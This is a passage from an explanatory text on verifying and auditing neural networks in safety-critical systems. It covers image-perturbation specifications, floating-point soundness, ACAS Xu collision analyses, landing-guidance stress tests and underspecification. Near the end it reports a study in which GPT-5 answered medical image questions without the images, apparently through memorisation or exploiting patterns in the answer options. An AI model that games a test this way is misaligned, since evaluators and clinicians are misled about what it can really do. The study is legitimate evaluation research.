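Brightness and contrast are the easy case. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) models them by replacing each pixel value p with ψp + φ, where ψ sets the contrast and φ the brightness. For a fixed picture, this is linear in ψ and φ, so one added layer expresses it exactly and the verifier searches over two numbers instead of 3,072. Letting φ range from −0.1 to 0.1 more than covers the passing cloud.

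Camera movement is harder, because a pixel's value follows an irregular curve as edges in the scene pass across it. Durand and colleagues at the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence derived a formula for this curve for flat objects such as traffic signs and road markings. Their method first fits straight lines above and below sample points on the curve. The curve might cross these lines between the samples, so the method uses a limit on the curve's steepness to calculate how far outwards the lines must move to guarantee that they enclose it. The verifier then works with the band between the lines.

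For networks that recognise handwritten digits, Durand and colleagues certified 76% of the images for sideways turns of up to 1°, 25% for turns of up to 5°, and none at 10°. They certified no traffic-sign images for any of six kinds of movement. However, 178 of the checks ran out of time, so some of those answers may be stable.

They also tested a network that tells pilots whether the runway is visible. They could prove that its answer stayed the same on 16% of the images when the camera moved by up to 10 cm, and on 1% when it turned by up to 1°. An aircraft approaching at 60 metres a second covers 10 cm in less than two milliseconds. The network had not been trained for robustness, so better training might raise these figures considerably. The method also assumes that nothing blocks the view, so it does not cover cases such as a sign half hidden by a branch.

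*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) starts from the hazard that an airborne detector fails to report a wildfire. The detector, from the defence company Elbit Systems, uses infrared images. One network picks out suspicious regions, and a second compares two successive frames of each region and gives a confidence score. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

For the second network, Refaeli and colleagues first tried to prove that a stronger fire never gets a lower score than a weaker one in the same place. They added a synthetic fire t to a real background b and used the verifier α,β-CROWN to check every image b + st, with the strength s ranging from 1 to 2. Because only s varies, α,β-CROWN settled all 2,011 cases, in under four minutes each on average. It proved the property for 1,134 of them. In the other 877 (44%), it found that some stronger version of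 the fire made the network less confident.

Lower confidence does not necessarily mean a missed fire, since the score may still exceed the threshold. The second property is closer to the hazard. It requires the score to stay above the threshold for every position of the fire within a pixel, every amount of blur that the sensor's manufacturing tolerances allow, and every intensity in the operating range. Four numbers now vary, and the verifier proved the property for only 548 backgrounds. It found counterexamples for 212 and ran out of time on 1,251, with a limit of four hours each. (Elsewhere the paper gives the number of blur cases as 1,698, which does not match these totals.)

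For this detector, far fewer proofs succeeded when the property was closer to the hazard. The counterexamples may be more useful than the proofs at this stage, because each one identifies a specific fire and background on which the network fails. Refaeli and colleagues trace these failures to background textures and use them to choose new training data. The proofs hold only for the sampled backgrounds and only for the second network, which never receives the image if the first network overlooks a region.

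The blur property also depends on a learned component. The manufacturer's model of the blur contains operations that the verifier cannot handle, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it. In tests on held-out data, the network's errors were smaller than the sensor's noise, but verifying that the network matches the manufacturer's model remains future work.

Engineers can also use a trained network to specify input changes that have no formula. A network trained on clear and snowy road scenes, for example, could turn one clear picture into many snowy ones by varying a few numbers, and the verifier could cover every value of those numbers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which develops specifications of this kind, acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the network that generates the changes. The certificate does not cover wet snow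 stuck to the lens if that network never learned to generate it.

### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

Most of these specifications start from an image whose correct answer is known and require that certain changes to the image not change the answer. A pedestrian detector has to find every pedestrian in any image, which is a broader requirement. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) raised the question of how to specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and the question is still open. In 2026, Refaeli and colleagues described defining the properties as a central challenge.

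*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) explains why the requirement is hard to formalize. It applies to all images that contain pedestrians, so someone has to define formally which images those are. Any procedure that could identify them without error would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the engineers could install it instead of the network.

Partial definitions have a related problem. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) discusses sufficient conditions for counting as a pedestrian and where the vocabulary for them would come from. A rule about heads and legs, for instance, is useless until someone defines which arrangements of pixels count as a head or a leg.

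Girard-Satabin and colleagues avoid the problem with a simulator. Engineers choose a configuration s, which includes the weather and the number and positions of the pedestrians, and the simulator g draws the image g(s). The property to prove is then that, for every s, the network's output f(g(s)) is correct for s. The engineers know the correct output because they placed the pedestrians themselves. The researchers proved a property of this form for a toy driving task.

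Such a proof covers every scene the simulator can generate, including those nobody has looked at, which no number of simulated tests can do. But it defines a pedestrian as whatever the simulator draws as one, so the proof may not cover a person in a carnival costume. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which the camera of a partly automated car failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. They note that human testers would struggle to think of such a case. The people who build a simulator could overlook it just as easily.

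*VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing systems with learned components, calls writing a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible" and instead sets the requirement for the whole system. A requirement such as "the car stays at least two metres from every pedestrian" involves only positions and distances, which engineers can measure in simulation or on a test track without defining a pedestrian in pixels. It also describes the hazard much more directly than any statement about a network's scores. But whether the car meets it depends on the camera, software and brakes as well as the network, so a proof about the network alone cannot establish that it does.

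## When the proved model is not the system that runs

A verifier analyses a file of weights and a mathematical description of what the network does with them. The deployed device runs a converted copy of that file on a particular chip. It gets its inputs from real sensors, and its outputs change what those sensors measure next. Any of these differences can mean that even a proof of the right property does not apply to the deployed device.

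### Rounding and the order of addition

Most verifiers treat a network's weights and outputs as real numbers with unlimited digits. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which store a fixed number of significant digits and a power of two. In single precision, the 32-bit format common for neural networks, the next number after 2²⁴ (16,777,216) is 16,777,218, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again. Computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, which uses 64 bits.

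The order of the terms also matters. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. One neuron may add up thousands of terms, and their order depends on the chip, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs the system processes together). When parallel processors share a sum, the order can change from one run to the next, which can change the output.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output of the real-number network, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. The paper proves that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness. For example, an interval verifier that calculates 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 from left to right gets the range [1, 1], which is correct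 for real numbers, but a device that calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in single precision gets 0. Rounding the verifier's bounds outwards would not help, because each step of its calculation is exact. Szász and colleagues also tested well-known verifiers on networks designed to expose this gap, and found none that was practically sound.

For ordinary networks, the danger from rounding seems small. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates on three normally trained image classifiers running in single precision. The search found them only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below the 0.14 to 0.3 that people use for these networks. It could have missed some at the larger radii, but a wet camera lens is probably a more urgent problem than rounding. The danger is greater when an auditor can't trust whoever supplied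 the weights, because deliberate manipulation can produce false certificates at ordinary radii.

One remedy is to make the device deterministic by fixing the order of operations, the precision and the rounding rule, and to have the verifier follow the same settings exactly. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are then sound for the deployed network. The certificate applies only to that configuration, so switching to a faster library would require a new certificate. Another remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole number of small, equal steps. Adding whole numbers is exact as long as the total fits in the available bits, so the order of addition no longer matters, and the rounding error after each multiplication has a known limit.

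Murray instead adds an allowance for rounding to the Lipschitz certificate. A network running in floating point has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its outputs differ by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore uses the constant of the network in exact arithmetic and certifies an input only if its margin exceeds Lε + E. L limits how fast the margin can change, and E limits the combined rounding error at the input and at any other input within ε of it. If L = 10, ε = 0.3 and E = 0.2, the margin has to exceed 3.2 instead of 3.

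Allowing for rounding errors makes little difference on easy tasks. For handwritten digits, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies falls from 95.4% to 95.2%. For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, it falls from 36.0% to 17.0%, though measuring the rounding errors against a double-precision run before release raises it to 27.5%. In 16-bit floating point, the method certifies nothing. It also assumes standard rounding rules, and Murray leaves fused operations and hardware-specific code to future work. Many leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, still assume exact real-number arithmetic throughout.

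### From the verified file to the device

Engineers often shrink a network before installing it. In quantization, they replace each weight with the nearest of about 256 values, so that it fits into eight bits. If the weights range from −1 to 1, these values are about 0.008 apart, and each weight moves by up to 0.004. In a neuron with 3,072 inputs of size 1, the sum could shift by 12 in the worst case, but the errors mostly cancel, and the shift is typically about 0.1. The original certificate does not cover the quantized network, because it is a different function.

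The engineers can verify the quantized network directly or use differential verification, which proves a bound on how far the outputs of two networks differ over a set of inputs. If the output of the altitude adviser's original network always stays at least 300 feet below the limit, and the quantized version's output always stays within 200 feet of the original's, then the quantized version also respects the limit. Murray points out that these comparisons also assume real arithmetic for both networks, so the engineers still need to account for rounding separately.

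A compiler translates the network into instructions for the chip. To save time, it may combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice, or merge a normalisation layer into the weights next to it. These changes make no difference in exact arithmetic but can alter the result in floating point. A compiler bug can alter the result even when the arithmetic is exact.

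Preprocessing is easier to overlook because it usually sits in a different file. Suppose the altitude adviser's developers rescaled each aircraft weight by subtracting 62 tonnes, the average in their data, and dividing by 6. If the installed code still subtracts 64, the average from an older data set, a 70-tonne aircraft becomes the input 1, which meant 68 tonnes in training. As with the crew's typing error, the adviser may recommend a level too high for the aircraft, even though the certificate still holds.

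A sensor can change while the software that processes its output stays the same. A garage may replace a car's camera with one that has a slightly wider lens, or a supplier's update may make the camera sharpen edges. Certificates around pictures taken before the change are then even less informative about pictures taken after it.

An auditor's simplest check is to compare cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's bytes. If the file given to the verifier and the file on the device have the same hash, they are for practical purposes identical. Quantizing or compiling a model changes its file, so the developers have to record the hash of the input file, the tool's version and settings, and the hash of the output file for each conversion. The auditor can then repeat the conversion and compare the hashes. The record also has to include the preprocessing code and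 its constants, since a hash of the weights alone would not reveal a preprocessing constant set to 64 instead of 62.

To check how the file behaves on the chip, which hashes cannot show, testers replay test vectors, which are stored inputs paired with the verified model's outputs. They run the production software on the target hardware and check that its outputs match the stored ones within a tolerance they set beforehand. They can take this tolerance from the certificate. If the certificate leaves 300 feet of slack, a difference of 5 feet is harmless, but one of 400 feet is not. The most useful vectors are those at the edges of the certified ranges and those where the verifier found the least slack.

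A replay also tests the rescaling if the vectors enter at the sensor interface, but not if they are fed straight into the network. Testers should use the same batch size as in service and repeat each vector many times, in case the outputs vary between runs. To test the sensor itself, they need a physical reference, such as a printed chart for a camera or an ice bath for a temperature probe.

Replay is still testing, so it covers only the vectors that somebody chose. If the network has few inputs, engineers can remove this limitation by adding a step that rounds every input to a grid before the network receives it, then running the network on every grid point. Five inputs with 100 values each make ten billion combinations, which take less than three hours at a million runs per second. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, note that this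 approach works for a network of any size or design, because it only requires running the network. If engineers do this on the target chip, and the chip is deterministic, the result also applies to the deployed arithmetic.

### ACAS Xu, one advisory at a time

A deployed network's outputs move an aircraft or a car, which changes the network's next inputs. A proof about a single run of the network leaves out this closed loop, even if the network on the device matches the verified one exactly. The best-studied example of this limitation is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

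ACAS Xu issues turn advisories to help a drone avoid another aircraft, the intruder. The five advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right. The designers precomputed a score for each advisory in a vast number of situations. Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude, and the previous advisory.

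The full table of scores needed hundreds of gigabytes. Even after the designers thinned it by a factor of 180, it covered 120 million situations and took up more than 2 gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that this is too much for certified avionics, and that certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores in 2.4 megabytes. Two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can change which one is chosen, and the training penalised such errors more heavily. In simulated encounters with noisy sensors, the network did better than the table on most measures. To speed up the calculation, the developers split it among 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the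 time to lost separation. Each has 300 neurons and takes the five remaining quantities as inputs.

Developers had tested earlier logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a bad advisory between the tested points. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier of that name and used it to check ten properties of the networks.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
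|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
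| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |
| Four properties that each require one particular advisory in one region | 1 each | Proved |

The researchers accepted the 35 failures because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. That judgement about the task could not have come from verification. The counterexample after "weak left" confirmed a disagreement with the original table that simulations had also shown, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, so its results were not fully guaranteed. Checking the first property took about four and a half days of computing time. Ladner and colleagues still use the ten properties as their ACAS Xu benchmark, with a time limit of about two minutes.

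The third property in the table, which sounds like protection against a head-on collision, covers only intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with the drone flying at 980 feet a second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. At those speeds they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the drone sideways by about 20 feet in that time, while a near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet at the same altitude. The proof establishes that the networks give consistent advice in this region, but if the aircraft are already at the same altitude, the advice comes far too late to prevent the near collision.

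### ACAS Xu in flight

Bak and Tran analysed whole encounters, in which the networks issue a new advisory every second and the drone turns accordingly. They made the conditions as favourable as they could: the sensors are perfect, the drone follows each advisory immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, beyond the range at which the system acts.

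Bak and Tran's method works backwards from the collision. It divides all possible near collisions into about 1.27 million small groups, by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each group, it calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and keeps only the states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision. It then repeats this step. If no earlier states remain, that group of collisions cannot happen. If the steps reach a state beyond 60,760 feet, there is a complete path from a normal start to a collision. To keep the number of cases finite, the method rounds the state to a grid before running the networks, so they replayed each path they found on the original networks without rounding.

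They usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one, the drone is too slow to get out of the way, even though it starts turning as soon as the intruder comes into range. In another, the drone is moving away from the path of an intruder behind it when the system turns it back into that path. Preprocessing probably caused a third, which is 159 seconds long. A few seconds before the collision, the intruder's direction passes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean the same direction, but the network's input jumps from one end of its range to the other, and the advisory switches from weak left to strong right.

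Random simulation found such cases far less efficiently. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million encounters under the same favourable conditions produced 17 near collisions on average. When the altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07, so most batches of that size would have contained none.

These collisions do not contradict the earlier proofs. Each of Reluplex's results covers one advisory from one network within a stated range of inputs, not what the aircraft does next. A collision develops over many advisories from several networks, and every advisory can satisfy all the proved properties. The ten properties were sensible checks on the networks, but nobody had shown that together they prevent collisions.

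Bak and Tran also proved that no encounter ends in a near collision when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second, which is part of its operating range. The proof took about 32 minutes. It covers the version with rounded states, so the original networks could in principle still fail at those speeds. They do fail at 964 feet a second, just below the proved range.

The findings concern networks that compress an early prototype, not equipment in service. Bak and Tran did not analyse the original table in the same way, so it is unclear whether the compression caused the faults or the table already had them. No system can prevent every collision, particularly with a fast intruder that manoeuvres, so designers measure how much a system lowers the overall risk. A system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as with the drone that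 turned back. Engineers have since proposed hybrid designs that use a table as a fallback for the networks.

### What closed-loop verification can handle now

Most current tools work forwards from a set of states. They bound the network's output with methods such as interval or linear bounds, calculate where the vehicle could be at the next step, and repeat. Excess width in the bounds builds up from step to step, as it does from layer to layer within a network. If the width grows by 5% a step, it is more than 11 times as large after 50 steps.

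Closed-loop verifiers therefore work best on short episodes with narrowly defined starting conditions, as their annual competition shows. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks. One benchmark uses VerticalCAS, a set of nine small networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes these networks as a proof of concept inspired by early ACAS X prototypes. In the benchmark, an intruding aircraft starts between 129 and 133 feet below the pilot's aircraft, which is descending at one of four exact rates. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart in altitude for ten seconds. If the pilot always responds with medium acceleration, the tool CORA proves that they do for the two slower descents and finds violations for the two faster ones. With the worst permitted response,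 only the slowest descent is safe.

CORA also verified five seconds of flight by a small quadrotor, whose state has 12 dimensions, in 33 seconds of computing. It reached no verdict on a 40-second spacecraft docking task. Simulated dockings looked stable, but the calculated set of possible states grew too large.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces this growth by treating all the time steps as one long calculation. Branch and bound can then split the vehicle's possible states at intermediate times as well as at the start. The paper's tool handled 10 of 12 problems from the previous year's competition, two more than CORA. In four of the ten, the requirement is false and the tool only calculated which states the vehicle could reach. No tool in the comparison solved spacecraft docking or the quadrotor, which was tested in a discrete-time version. Akinwande and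 colleagues still call scalability the central obstacle, because current tools cannot handle the network sizes and complicated motion of real autonomous vehicles.

These methods also stop at a fixed time, so a proof about five seconds of flight does not cover the sixth. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, describes an alternative called VerSAILLE that has no time limit. Engineers first prove, from the equations of motion, that any controller that stays within certain limits keeps the aircraft safe indefinitely. They then turn those limits into a specification for a single run of the network, which an ordinary verifier can check. If the network meets the specification, the closed loop is safe, provided that the real aircraft moves as the equations predict. Reluplex's ten properties came without an argument linking them to collisions. Researchers have demonstrated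 VerSAILLE on airborne collision-avoidance benchmarks.

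## Building stress tests from the task and its hazards

No current proof covers a whole landing, from the first sight of the runway to the last correction before touchdown, so an auditor of a landing system has to rely heavily on tests. The auditor should begin with the task and work out which failures could hurt someone and what might cause them, rather than begin with the model and try whatever kinds of noise and blur the testing software offers.

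*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) is a good example because it describes the hazards, data and failures of a camera-based landing system in unusual detail. The team wrote the report for the FAA at Daedalean, a Swiss avionics company. Their system photographs the view ahead six times a second. A neural network called the detector finds the runway, and software crops the picture to that area and resizes it to 128 by 128 pixels. A second network, the extractor, estimates six numbers that describe the runway's outline, such as the position of the point where its edges would meet. Conventional code combines these with the runway's width, taken from a database, to calculate the aircraft's position, and a filter smooths the results over time.

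### From hazards to model errors

The auditor first lists what can go wrong in the landing, without considering the networks. For a pilot flying in daylight and good visibility, Balduzzi and colleagues rate a loss of guidance as minor, because the pilot can land by eye. They rate guidance that is wrong but looks right as major. If an autopilot follows that guidance, the rating becomes catastrophic, because the aircraft could fly into the ground, and the design assurance level of the guidance function rises from C to A. The major rating assumes that pilots notice a wrong display by looking outside, so the auditor should test that assumption too, for example in a simulator.

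The next step is to trace each hazard back to the errors that could cause it. Engineers often draw this as a fault tree, which starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. In Daedalean's tree, guidance can be wrong because the system locks onto the wrong runway or something that isn't a runway, the crew selects the wrong runway, or the database contains the wrong dimensions. The system may also lose the runway and continue from an estimate of where it should be. For the crew to get no warning, the warning function must fail as well.

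### Conditions and coverage

The auditor then asks which conditions make each error more likely. A low sun can hide the runway from the detector, a parallel runway can lead the system to choose the wrong one, and a sharp turn can move the runway far across the frame between pictures. The operating domain sets the ranges to consider. Here it covers distances of 0.3 to 2 nautical miles, approach angles of 2.5 to 8 degrees, visibility above 4 kilometres and a sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon, on hard-surfaced runways with clear markings. The system should guide the aircraft correctly inside these limits. Conditions just outside them are also worth testing, because the system should give no guidance there.

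No list of conditions will be complete. On one test flight, the system briefly tracked a river because its two bridges looked like the ends of a runway, which few auditors would have anticipated. Automated searches can find some failures that nobody listed, and coverage measures can at least show which of the listed conditions lack data.

To measure coverage, Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of each of three position quantities into ten intervals, giving 1,000 cells. Their training and validation pictures fell into about 700 of them. The empty cells were mostly situations too dangerous to fly just to collect data, such as a steep approach from far off to one side. They also found that the pictures included too little bad weather, no desert backgrounds and no runways wider than 50 metres. A simulator can fill such gaps, and the team used one to generate 30,000 pictures, but the results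 then depend on how realistic the simulator is.

The 70% figure overstates coverage, because a single picture fills a cell and the grid leaves out most of the operating domain. Adding the camera's direction, pitch and roll, again in ten intervals each, would make a million cells, and the project's roughly 200,000 real pictures could fill at most a fifth of them. Better measures are hard to find. In *MLEAP*, a project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues (2024) identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. None of the methods they tried could isolate even a few of these, and all of them needed expert interpretation. Coverage measures are therefore more useful for finding gaps than for showing that none remain.

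### Severity levels and where the change enters

The auditor turns each condition into a parameter with several levels. For glare, the auditor might place the sun ahead of the aircraft at 40, 20, 10 and 6 degrees above the horizon, and also at 2 degrees to test behaviour outside the limits.

Physical units make it harder for a developer to choose arbitrary severity levels that the system is sure to pass, because anyone can check weather records and flight logs to see how often aircraft meet those levels. A setting such as "blur level 5" in a software library can't be checked this way. Some real conditions, such as dirt on a lens, have no natural scale either. In such cases, the auditor should report the result at every level, so that readers can see where performance starts to fall.

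Testers also have to introduce each change at the point where it would occur in reality. Daedalean's camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds, so at dusk its pictures were darker than the pilot's view. A tester who darkens a stored midday picture keeps details that the real camera would have lost in noise. Testers who alter the 128-pixel picture bypass the detector. They would have missed most of the faults in the test flights, including the one involving the river and a failure to find a runway in low light, because those faults arose in the detector. One fault arose because the computer could run the detector at most once every 1.4 seconds. Altered pictures would have revealed it only on the actual hardware.

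### Setting the pass criterion

A stress test is relevant to the task if the condition occurs in service, the test introduces the change where it would really arise, and the measure tracks harm. The measure is easy to get wrong. An error in height means much more to a pilot than an error of ten pixels. The system's guidance ends 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, where an aircraft on a three-degree approach is about 32 metres up. At that point, an error of 0.3 degrees in the displayed deviation from the approach path corresponds to about 8 metres of height.

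But a criterion based only on the approach angle can miss errors in distance and height. The calculated distance and height both scale with the runway's width, so if the database gives a width 10% too small, both come out 10% too small and the angle hardly changes. In one test flight, a slightly wrong recorded width made the system underestimate distance and height while the angle stayed within 0.3 degrees.

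Successive pictures look alike, and Balduzzi and colleagues found that the extractor's errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 pictures. The filter cannot average out these errors as it could independent ones. A limit on how long the guidance may stay wrong therefore reflects the hazard better than an average error per picture.

An auditor might write part of the suite as follows, with the numbers chosen here only for illustration.

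| Hazard | Condition | Levels | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance to the wrong runway | Parallel runways in view | None, one, two | Never guides to a runway that the pilot did not select |
| Believable but wrong height | Database width too small | 10%, 20%, 30% | Height error under 8 metres where guidance ends, or a warning |
| Loss of guidance in a turn | Roll | 10°, 20°, 30° | Guidance returns within 2 seconds, and the display stays blank until then |
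| Wrong guidance in glare | Sun ahead of the aircraft | 40°, 20°, 10°, 6°; 2° is outside the limits | Height error under 8 metres inside the limits; no guidance outside them |

Testers also need a reference measurement accurate enough to check the criterion. Daedalean compared its guidance with GPS positions, which it assumed to be uncertain by 10 metres, so those flights could not have shown whether the system met an 8-metre limit.

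The auditor should fix the criteria before anyone sees the results, as Balduzzi and colleagues recommend. Their own report shows how results can tempt people to change the criteria. When they calculated performance bounds for the extractor, they left out one runway because its errors were biased and would have skewed the next stage of the analysis. They disclosed this and suggested that the network had lacked training data. An audit with criteria set in advance would have counted that runway as a failure.

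### Null controls

Null controls, like the shuffled labels in Bindra's tests of EEG decoders, can reveal a bug in the test software or a model that gets its answers from something irrelevant. For the landing system, the simplest control is to blur the whole image, which should make good guidance impossible.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested three approaches by blurring the whole image, only the runway, or only the background. If the extractor uses the runway, blurring the runway should increase the errors about as much as blurring everything, while blurring the background should have little effect. In nearly all cases, the errors were much larger with the runway blurred than with the background blurred. The team marked for further study a few stretches of 8 to 20 seconds that an average over the whole approach could have hidden.

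Pictures without a runway provide another control. The system includes an out-of-distribution check meant to reject inputs unlike the network's training data. The team tested it on objects that the detector had mistaken for runways during flight. At the chosen threshold, the check accepted 96.4% of real runways, and 98.6% of the pictures it accepted were real runways. (The report defines these percentages in terms of rejected pictures, but only this reading fits how they change with the threshold.) The real runways it rejected were hard to see, very distant or very close.

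These figures concern only one kind of unfamiliar input, and the check was unfinished and switched off during the test flights. It also relies on the networks' own estimates of their uncertainty, which can be too low on unfamiliar runways, where a warning would be most useful. About 68% of errors should fall within one standard deviation, but in an evaluation during training, on runways kept out of the training data, only 22% to 27% did for three of the six outputs.

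### Results by condition

The same evaluation shows why an average can mislead. The extractor's median error in the in-image distance to the runway's near end was 1.6 pixels on randomly held-out images, but 17.3 pixels on runways excluded from training, where one error in twenty exceeded 312 pixels. The random set was easier partly because it included images taken a fraction of a second before or after training images. A combined average would depend mainly on how many images of each kind the testers included.

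Daedalean flew the system in a small Cessna in Florida in March 2021, with FAA staff on board. The report's summary gives the number of approaches as 18, but its list of figures shows 20. The results varied a lot with the conditions.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Clear day, runway used in training | Accurate guidance on a normal approach |
| Clear day, sharp turns on the approach | Lost the runway on two approaches and found it again after a few seconds |
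| Clear day, unseen runway with a parallel neighbour | Good guidance on two of four approaches, none on the other two |
| Severe glare, another unseen runway | Guidance on all three approaches, with distance and height slightly too low on one |
| Sunset and after, runway with little training data | Engaged at 1.4 nautical miles, then later and later as the light faded |
| Low light, well outside the operating limits | No guidance |

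AVweb (2022), an aviation news site, summarised the flights as showing "robust performance". That description fits the approaches in glare, but not those to the unseen runway, where the system gave no guidance half the time. Under the hazard analysis, those two approaches were minor failures, less serious than wrong guidance, because the system detected that its estimates were too uncertain and withheld them. The FAA pilots also reported that the system failed to detect the runway in the evening when they could still see it. The flights included only a few approaches in each condition, so they reveal kinds of failure but not how often they occur.

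### Equal scores, different models

Even good results apply only to the exact weights that were tested. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, retrained the same networks on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that are equally accurate on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

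Suppose, for example, that every picture used to train the runway system shows both the runway's edges and the approach lights beside it. A network can do well by relying on either, and chance in training may decide which it uses. Testing on held-out pictures from the same airports cannot show which one the network relies on, but testing on pictures from an airport without the lights would.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on about 300 million images. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

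| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Retrained copies of a ResNet-50 score almost the same on an ordinary test. On pixelated images, however, a copy one standard deviation above the mean scores almost five percentage points higher than a copy one standard deviation below it. The copies differ much less on images with altered brightness or on ObjectNet. Retraining therefore affects performance a lot under some stresses and little under others, and nobody can tell which from the ordinary test score.

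The medical results are more mixed. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). For ten copies of a skin-disease classifier, the researchers compared accuracy across skin types, then shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation chance would produce. Accuracy varied more than expected on only one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03), and four comparisons would produce at least one value that low by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call this result exploratory.

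Daedalean's work a year later provides some support from a system that has flown. Its extractor consists of four copies that differ only in their starting weights, and the system treats disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar input. The copies disagreed more than Balduzzi and colleagues expected given their similarity, and the team named instability in the models as a possible reason. Using the disagreement as a warning is a sensible response to underspecification, but it fails when all four copies make the same mistake. An auditor should still rerun the suite after every retraining, even if the data and code are unchanged.

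### A stress test of medical models

General-purpose models raise similar problems. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on multiple-choice medical questions with images. On questions from the journal *NEJM*, GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. On questions from *JAMA*, removing the images lowered its score only from 86.6% to 82.9%. GPT-5 could answer many of these questions without the images, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

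As a stricter null control, the researchers then took 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, and removed the images. GPT-5 still scored 37.7%, compared with 66.3% with the images and the 20% expected from guessing. Gu and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised questions available online, or may exploit patterns in the options. When they replaced all four wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, which suggests it had been relying on the original set of options.

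Some of the other tests are less conclusive. Shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-5's score without images from 66 correct answers to 56, which the researchers interpret as a sign that it relies on their order. With images, shuffling raised the score by eight answers, which they say may be chance. The fall of ten might also be chance, although the other models' scores fell too. In another test, the researchers took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. It still followed the new image about half the time, and the researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

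Measuring accuracy weakens the suite as a test of clinical safety. Images sometimes fail to load in a hospital, and the safe response, which a doctor would want, is to point out that the image is missing. Accuracy penalises this response, and the older GPT-4o refused so often that it scored only 3.4%, far below guessing. An audit should instead count how often a model gives a confident answer without the image it needs.

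### Keeping tests hidden and up to date

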